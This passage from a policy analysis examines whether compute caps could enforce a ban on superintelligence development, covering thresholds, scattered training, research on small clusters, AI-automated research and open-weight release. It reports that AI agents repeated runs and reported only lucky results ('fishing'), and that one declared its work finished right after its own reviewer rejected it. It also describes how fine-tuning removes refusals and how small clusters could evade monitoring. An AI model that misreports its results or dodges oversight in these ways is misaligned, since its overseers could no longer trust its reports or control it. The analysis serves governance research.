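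New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also required a frontier model's compute to cost more than $100 million. At the price DeepSeek assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million. If hardware keeps giving 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, a run of that size would cost less than $100 million in little more than a year, and the cost test would stop covering it even without better algorithms.

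The European Union set a lower threshold than California and counts more computation toward it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Act's recitals include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the American compliance threshold to be lowered to 10^25.

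Counting single runs also leaves out most of what an AI company does with its chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and the facilities behind it at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A run of 10^26 operations at DeepSeek's price would cost less than 2 percent of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could stay below every threshold for a single run and still have an enormous advantage over a group with 16 chips.

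### Capability from post-training and inference

A threshold works best if most of a model's ability comes from one large pre-training run, which was roughly the case until 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance by as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. By the formula, a tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary progress at g = 3, and this one came mostly from a stage of training that older estimates of g ignore.

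Regulators can deal with part of this by counting all the compute used to develop a model. That includes the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning and to produce synthetic examples from a larger model for a smaller one. If the rule counts only the final adjustment of the weights, a developer can keep most of the compute out of the total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for a similar reason. A distilled model looks extraordinarily efficient only because someone else supplied the compute to train the model it learned from.

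A cap on pre-training alone might be worse than no cap, because it would push developers toward reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears a limit on loss would do the same. 机器之心 adds that developers might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage to escape the cap. Anthropic's automated audits give some reason to think this shift would be less safe. Among four models that went through post-training together, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19), and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best (2.67). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test.

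Inference is a harder problem, since none of it counts as training. Running DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, two for each active parameter. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s at a tenth of their peak speed could generate nearly two billion tokens a day. The owner could use those tokens for long chains of reasoning, or for thousands of attempts at the same problem, and the training total would stay at zero.

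How much this matters depends on how much inference a dangerous result requires. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it can raise a model's abilities to a dangerous level. But if that takes a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and those would already be under inspection. The worst case for a ban is a model that becomes dangerous only after a month of inference on a small cluster, since testers would have to run it that long to find out.

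### Training across many sites

A limit on cluster size assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. Developers have been learning to spread a run across several sites whose chips exchange results over ordinary networks. Waiting for results from other sites makes the run somewhat less efficient, but spreading it out changes what inspectors can see.

Suppose a hundred owners each have 16 unmonitored H100s. Together they could perform 10^24 operations in about a week if they lost no time to communication, and in several weeks if they lost a lot. Each site would contribute only 10^22 operations, so an inspector who visited one would find that both the cluster and the amount of work it had done were lawful. Only the combined total would break the rule, so detecting the violation would require knowing that the sites were working together.

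Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed, or lower the permitted size. Internet providers could look for the traffic that a shared run produces, though a competent group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for the organisers. Lowering the permitted size is the most reliable of these, but each reduction brings more owners under inspection, and governments already have to lower the limit as efficiency improves.

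Efficiency gains and scattered training make each other worse. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run that needs a hundred small sites today would need about eleven in two years and only one or two in four. A secret shared by a hundred site owners is likely to leak, but one or two owners can keep it. The risk from scattered training therefore depends more on how far the compute requirement has fallen than on networking technology.

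### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. A treaty could do this automatically, with a cap that starts at 10^24 and falls by a factor of three each year unless the parties agree otherwise. This would address the problem with MIRI's consensus rule, because a government would need the other side's consent to stop the cap from falling rather than to lower it.

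But somebody has to choose the rate in advance, and mistakes compound. If the cap falls threefold a year while efficiency improves sixfold, the cap is twice too loose after one year and 16 times too loose after four. If it falls sixfold a year while efficiency only doubles, it is 81 times too strict after four years, and the law forbids much harmless work. Either mistake is possible given present estimates.

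Regulators could correct the schedule as evidence comes in. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. The method is accurate enough to prompt a closer look, but it is a poor basis for changing a criminal law. A ban would also leave officials with fewer new frontier models to measure.

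A cap that keeps falling will eventually reach the compute that consumer hardware can supply in a year. A top gaming card can sustain very roughly 10^14 operations a second in training, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A cap that starts at 10^24 falls to that level in just over five years at g = 3, and in a little over three at g = 6. If the performance of gaming cards at a given price also grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the cap reaches their level in under four years at g = 3, and in about two and a half at g = 6. MIRI's restrictions on chip research are meant to prevent such hardware gains, though they would have to cover gaming chips.

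Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers control lost through algorithmic progress almost impossible to regain, because a published method can't be made secret again. To avoid inspections of people's homes, a treaty could set a minimum for the compute cap, perhaps 10^22 FLOP. Under the schedule of threefold cuts, the cap would reach that minimum in about four years. After that, only slower algorithmic research could keep the compute needed for dangerous training above the cap.

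## Whether a compute cap also slows the research

Researchers need compute to develop new methods, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas. If finding and confirming good methods takes large experiments, efficiency would rise more slowly under a cap than the published rates suggest, and every threshold would stay effective longer. If a few chips are enough, efficiency gains would continue, and only a research ban like the one in the MIRI agreement could stop them.

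### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied methods that developers had adopted. Barnett started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, worked back through the three earlier models they were based on, and listed 36 innovations in pre-training, from the transformer to ways of cutting text into tokens. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the original paper and, where the information was available, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

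Some famous ideas took very little compute to develop. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at half its peak speed could repeat all their experiments in a day. The innovation that took the most compute, a way of training a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost none, because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked.

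Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

All 36 projects on the full list used less than 10^24 operations in total, so MIRI's upper training limit would not have blocked any of them. Twenty-four used less than 10^22, the level below which nobody needs permission. Hardware figures exist for 23 projects, and 16 of those would each fit on the 16 H100s that MIRI leaves unmonitored. The other seven are all methods for spreading a model or its training over many chips, which the owner of a small cluster would hardly need.

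Hardware figures are missing for ten of the twelve projects that used more than 10^22 operations, which probably makes small clusters look more useful than they are. But someone with a small cluster could still do some of that work, given enough time. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws, which tell developers how to balance a model's size against its training data, took about 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could repeat them in five months.

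A more serious problem is that papers leave out most of the failed experiments, and often the later tests that showed a method still worked in a much larger model. Even if the true totals were ten times the published ones, half of the innovations would still be under 10^22. Barnett also had no data on methods that closed companies keep secret, and did not study post-training.

Other features of the study make caps look more effective than they would be. These researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to conserve it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

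However, among projects that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than chip prices fell. If that continued, the typical project in 2028 would use 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would have more effect. Some of the increase probably happened because researchers could get more compute, not because they needed it.

### Limits on runs and limits on research

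The kind of cap matters as much as its level. Barnett considers limits on the total compute a researcher may use in a given period, such as 10^21 operations a month. The MIRI draft instead limits the size of each training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at half its peak speed, could finish a run of 10^22 operations in under four minutes and do more than 400 of them a day without needing permission for any.

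A limit on single runs would therefore leave the largest companies with enormous capacity for small experiments. The MIRI agreement's research ban would prevent them from using that capacity to improve general-purpose AI. A treaty that relied on compute limits alone would have to limit the total compute each organisation uses for research, and inspectors would have to count its runs as well as measure them.

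A limit on single runs would still stop companies from testing a method at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Such tests matter for methods whose benefits grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's do.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory with less compute could hire more people to choose its experiments carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

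The value of σ makes a large difference. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important and a government removes 99 percent of the compute. In the standard formula, research effort falls to about 35 percent of its old level if σ is 2.6, to 10 percent if σ is 1, and to 1 percent if σ is close to zero. Tripling the number of researchers would restore the old pace if σ is 2.6, but no number of researchers would be enough if σ is close to zero.

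*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

They also tried a second model, on the theory that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

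near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute / training compute of frontier models

These experiments became more expensive over the decade because AI models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. The same companies' behaviour therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on which economic model is right.

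The data can't show whether a compute cap would also slow research. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. The formula also gives implausible results at the extremes. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights, researchers with no computers would keep working at about a third of their normal pace.

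Even if the near-frontier model is right, it supports a cap less strongly than it seems to. If a treaty cut both research compute and the largest permitted run by a factor of 100, the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. Researchers could keep improving methods for the smaller permitted models at the old pace, and the cap would mainly slow the discovery of methods for models too large to build legally.

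The debate began over whether AI systems that do research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below. Skilled AI labour would then weaken a compute cap most when σ is above 1, where the cap is already weakest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that research could also run short of human labour, or of compute for training and for running the AI researchers.

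Tadepalli works out how tightly human labour limits partly automated research:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how well one task can substitute for another. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, even unlimited compute raises capacity to no more than 100 times what the humans could do alone. If AI does 50 percent, the limit is four times. Until AI can do every task, a ban that keeps scientists out of the field therefore also limits what AI can do there.

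### What people have discovered on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a more direct example of research on a small cluster. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. They publish their code and must repeat the run enough times to show that the result wasn't luck. A run of the original version took about 7 × 10^18 operations by the six-times rule, so it would take more than 1,300 such runs to reach 10^22.

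The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on LessWrong, most of the speedup came from using fewer operations rather than from keeping the chips busier.

Much of the improvement came from catching up with existing work. METR (2026) classified every record and found that ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6. Invention became more common as the contestants ran out of existing ideas to borrow. Invented ideas account for a third of the records since January 2025, compared with one of the first 20. Over that later period, training time halved in about 14 months, a gain of roughly 1.9 times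 a year.

The one early invention, Muon, turned out to be important. Released in October 2024, it is an optimizer, the rule for updating a model's weights after each training step. According to the contest's own page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), models trained with it learn about 1.5 times as much from the same data as models trained with the usual optimizer. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. A treaty that limited compute but not research would have allowed the experiments that produced Muon to run on an uninspected cluster.

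Keller Jordan, the contest's organiser, concedes that some of its other tricks probably won't work in larger models, but he reports one encouraging test. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the October 2024 recipe matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for an earlier recipe. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), reported beating GPT-2's overall score for about $73 in three hours on one eight-chip machine. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. Cheaper hardware explains part of the difference, but Karpathy credits the contest with many of the recent improvements.

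### AI systems as researchers

The contest also shows what AI can contribute. METR found four records credited jointly to an AI system and a person by March 2026. None involved a deep idea, though recent human entries were similar. One of the systems found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months.

Two months later the AI company Prime Intellect had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on a version of the contest in which entrants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change little except the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the systems made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and that Opus lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The systems were good at tuning and combining methods that people had published. When the rules required new ideas, neither system improved on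 the starting point.

By August the models were better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 further runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 started from 3,290 and reached 2,726 in less than nine days on eight chips, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, closed 52 percent. No model found a fundamentally new method, and the best did well mainly because they tested their ideas more carefully than the others.

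Speed contests suit AI because a computer can score every attempt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a post-training method as good as one people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol apparently reused older techniques and achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

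Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and reported the lucky results. Fable 5 called this "fishing" in its notes. Newer models that seemed to remember the human paper did better, but still did not match its results. This suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult for them, and that a published method isn't automatically useful to an AI that has read about it.

In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. MIT Technology Review quotes Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study, as saying they were "nowhere close to the mark" for a top conference. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project finished seven hours early, just after its own automated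 reviewer had rejected the work. Another spent its whole $3,000 in about two days, with 100 hours left. Two papers are a small sample, and knowing their own answers may have biased the graders, but that bias is unlikely to explain the agents' poor use of time and money.

The AI companies report more success, usually on narrower work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe Anthropic agents that outperformed human researchers on one well-defined problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. But gentic.news reports that the winning method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. AI agents that do research on small models evidently face the same problem of scale as human researchers.

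OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

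MIRI's drafters assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to superintelligence just by being run. That still looks right for models working alone on open questions, at least those tested this summer, but no longer for programming, tuning and running experiments. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI had already automated a major part of AI research by taking over so much coding. A small group of skilled people could supply the ideas and let AI do most of the rest.

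### Research through permitted inference

The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models. A company that sells access to a model would often struggle to recognise banned research, because a request to speed up numerical code looks much the same whether the code predicts the weather or trains a language model. With an open-weight model, no company sees the requests.

The research needs only modest hardware. Prime Intellect's two-week campaign in May used about 14,000 chip-hours for experiments, which 16 chips could supply in five weeks. The AI systems also processed 23.9 billion tokens. At the rate estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V3, nearly two billion a day, the same 16 chips could process them in about 12 more days. Many of the tokens were repeated text, which takes little compute to process, so the real time might be shorter. Someone with 16 chips and a good enough open model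 could therefore repeat the campaign in under two months without using a monitored cluster. Kimi K3 may already be good enough, since in August it reached 2,930 steps, the same count as Opus 4.7's record in May.

Governments could slow such a group by lowering the 16-chip limit. They could also make it a crime to direct an AI to do banned research, though that would deter companies and universities more than one person working with software at home. It would be more practical for developers to stop releasing the weights of models that are better at research than those already public. A secret group would then have to rely on the older models.

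### How much longer a threshold would last

Suppose that a cap prevents half of all innovations, as in Barnett's strictest cases, and that each innovation contributes equally to efficiency. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under a cap of 10^24 operations after 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

METR cites estimates for models of GPT-2's size that also put the gains at 1.6 or 1.7 times a year. But those gains include ideas borrowed from labs with far more compute, so researchers who had only small machines might have been slower. Innovations also differ greatly in value, and the ones on Barnett's list that took a lot of compute include DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and the Chinchilla scaling laws.

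Doubling the life of a threshold would be a benefit, but it would require a cap on research hardware or total research compute. A 10^24 limit on single runs would extend the threshold's life much less. It would slow the testing of new methods in very large models and the search for methods that help only at that scale. Work on optimizers, tokenisation, number formats and faster code would continue, and so, probably, would much of post-training. If compute and labour are substitutes, better AI researchers would also offset part of the delay from the cap. A halt lasting decades would need the research ban as well, however hard that is to enforce.

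## Whether released weights can be contained

A small group with 16 chips can automate research only if somebody has published a model good enough to do it. Whether a prohibition can prevent that depends on who has the weights. Many people already hold copies of today's open models. A developer that has not yet published a model's weights can still keep them private, and a government can order it to. Even then, a competitor may copy some of the private model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

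### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A recall order would have to reach every copy of the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could delete them, which would stop casual downloads, but anyone who had kept a copy could post it again. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly.

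Copies also become hard to recognise. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The equipment at least stayed where it was installed, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't mention where it came from.

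The investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen would bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That could work reasonably well, because contractors have to account for their software and have contracts to lose, but it would not stop criminals or hobbyists from using the models.

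The chairmen also want the United States to build competitive open models of its own. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation with a similar aim. Both proposals respond to a fear of dependence on China. They would also put more powerful weights into circulation, making a superintelligence ban harder to enforce.

### What a cap on post-training allows

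Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Since the weights of many are public, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to prevent large changes to them. Their agreement would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training. Post-training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need permission, as would runs above that size for new models.

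For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, the cap works out as:

10^23 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

| Further training of DeepSeek-V3 | 10^22 FLOP, no permission needed | 10^23 FLOP, the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 45 billion | 450 billion |
| Share of the original pre-training compute | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| Time on 16 H100s at peak speed | 7 days | 73 days |
| Time at half the peak speed | 15 days | 146 days |
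| Chip rental at DeepSeek's assumed price | $16,000 | $160,000 |

The cap is generous by the standards of 2024. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took about 6 × 10^21 operations, and the cap would let anyone use sixteen times as many without asking permission.

Turning V3 into a strong reasoning model took more computation. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4.0 × 10^24 operations in total. Subtracting V3's pre-training leaves about 7 × 10^23, or seven times the cap. Both estimates are rough, so the difference could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it suggests that the cap would have stopped DeepSeek from making R1 the way it did. If post-training methods become three times as efficient each year, as pre-training methods may, a developer could make the same improvement under the cap within two years.

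A more recent case shows how much post-training can now improve a model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, two months after publishing GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training. The new model scored 50 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on the company's own coding test and more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai says the hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks.

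So MIRI is right to limit post-training separately. It is much less clear whether 10^23 is the right limit, since that depends on how much compute a jump like Z.ai's requires, which will fall.

The cap also applies to each run, and the draft does not specify whether successive runs on one model add up. With public weights, ten groups could each add 9 × 10^21 operations and publish the result for the next group to continue. Together they would come close to the cap, and none would have needed permission. The drafters could make the cap cover all training since a model's release, but someone who downloads a modified model may have no record of how much training others had already done.

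Inspectors would not visit a cluster of 16 chips, so compliance would depend on the owner's honesty. Memory is a more practical obstacle. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes. Training all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the usual way takes almost 11,000 gigabytes, or roughly 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the running records that training needs. The owner would instead have to train a small set of added parameters or keep moving data to and from slower memory. The first option is common and works well for many tasks, so limited memory would hinder ambitious changes more than modest ones.

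### How far open models trail closed ones

Models that were already public when a ban started would remain available. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. It estimated a four-month gap for the first months of 2026, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

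US government testers have found longer delays. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Governments have measured hacking more closely than any other ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

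The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions may accidentally leak into training data, so the private-test figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

A model that is well behind the best models on average can still sometimes complete an attack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the British and American institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, but in one attempt out of ten it completed the whole attack. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a model that usually succeeds, although the simulated network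 had no defenders to notice the attempts.

Open developers have also kept up while using much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that seven leading open models released between July 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. All seven exceed MIRI's training cap, but none reaches the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. The newest of them, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, though Epoch calls that figure speculative.

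In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. These models are much smaller than the ones they match, so the short lag reflects better methods and data as well as better hardware. For a ban that tolerates existing models, the ability to run one at home is what matters, even if the owner could not train it there.

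These lags give a prohibition a rough deadline. If governments froze the leading companies today but left open developers alone, models about as good as today's best would probably be public by the summer of 2027, and comparable models might run on a gaming computer by the end of that year. These estimates are based on past releases and could be wrong in either direction, especially since open developers may depend on learning from closed models.

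### Testing a model as an attacker would

Before release, a developer can still test what other people could turn its model into. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests, which is of little use when anyone can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead acted as the attacker. They assumed a skilled team with at least $1 million for chips that could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training. At DeepSeek's price, $1 million would buy about six times the compute that MIRI's post-training cap permits.

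They first made a version that almost never refused requests but was about as capable as the original. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and separately at hacking. On four biology tests, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model roughly equalled o3 and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

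A model's refusals can hide its abilities. The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on a test of written biology questions because it declined to answer them. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts on that test, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking even after this training, and the company released it. Such testing provides about the best evidence a developer could give for a release, and a regulator could reasonably demand it.

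The evaluation by Wallace and colleagues would need changes before it could support a superintelligence ban. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was nowhere near the High level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to raise it much. Self-improvement is the ability that matters most for a ban, and Z.ai's experience a year later makes their assumption look unsafe.

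OpenAI also gave considerable weight to how much gpt-oss added to what existing open models could do. That makes sense for a single company deciding whether to publish. But if every developer reasons this way, each can defend a small increase in capability over the last release, and the increases add up. A prohibition would need a limit that doesn't change when another developer publishes a model.

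### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers could also build a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms connected with biological threats, about 8 percent of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder one, a small AI model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

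The filtered models performed much worse than an unfiltered model on the dangerous subjects and equally well on everything else tested. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text, but the models were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

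However, the attack took only about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the six-times rule. MIRI's post-training cap of 10^23 operations is about 8,000 times higher, enough to train a model of this size on 2.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as in its original training. Someone with that much compute and the right texts could probably teach the model the subject. Filtering therefore protects best against people with little money or expertise, who are also the most numerous.

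The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a tool. Partial filtering may achieve even less. OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge.

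Filtering training data works when developers can identify and remove specific facts. The abilities behind superintelligence, such as planning, programming and designing experiments, come from most of the training data, and a model without them would be of little use. Filtering could make open models safer in biology, but it would do very little to support a superintelligence ban.

### Delays, licences and export rules

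Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published it under a licence that permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

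Two weeks was too short for defenders to prepare. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It did so for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A longer delay would have given Mozilla time to speed up its updates. But a delay prevents a release only if someone has the power to refuse it when the delay ends. The British and American institutes published their test of Kimi K3 four days before the deadline that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had set for releasing the weights, and neither institute could have stopped the company.

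Licences can restrict what people do with a model after release. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could also forbid customers to use a model for restricted research. Companies with lawyers would mostly obey such terms, but a secret project would ignore them. A law could also require hosting sites to check that officials had approved a model before offering it, but people can share large files without a hosting site.

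The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights, design and usage information, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The seven open models whose training compute Epoch AI estimated all fall below that threshold, so they would keep the exemption unless the European Commission decided on other grounds that they posed systemic risk.

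European rules are also less strict about modification. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, eleven times MIRI's post-training cap.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply. The rule had exempted published weights, reflecting American support for open models. A superintelligence ban could not include the same exemption, because a developer could then escape the control by publishing its model.

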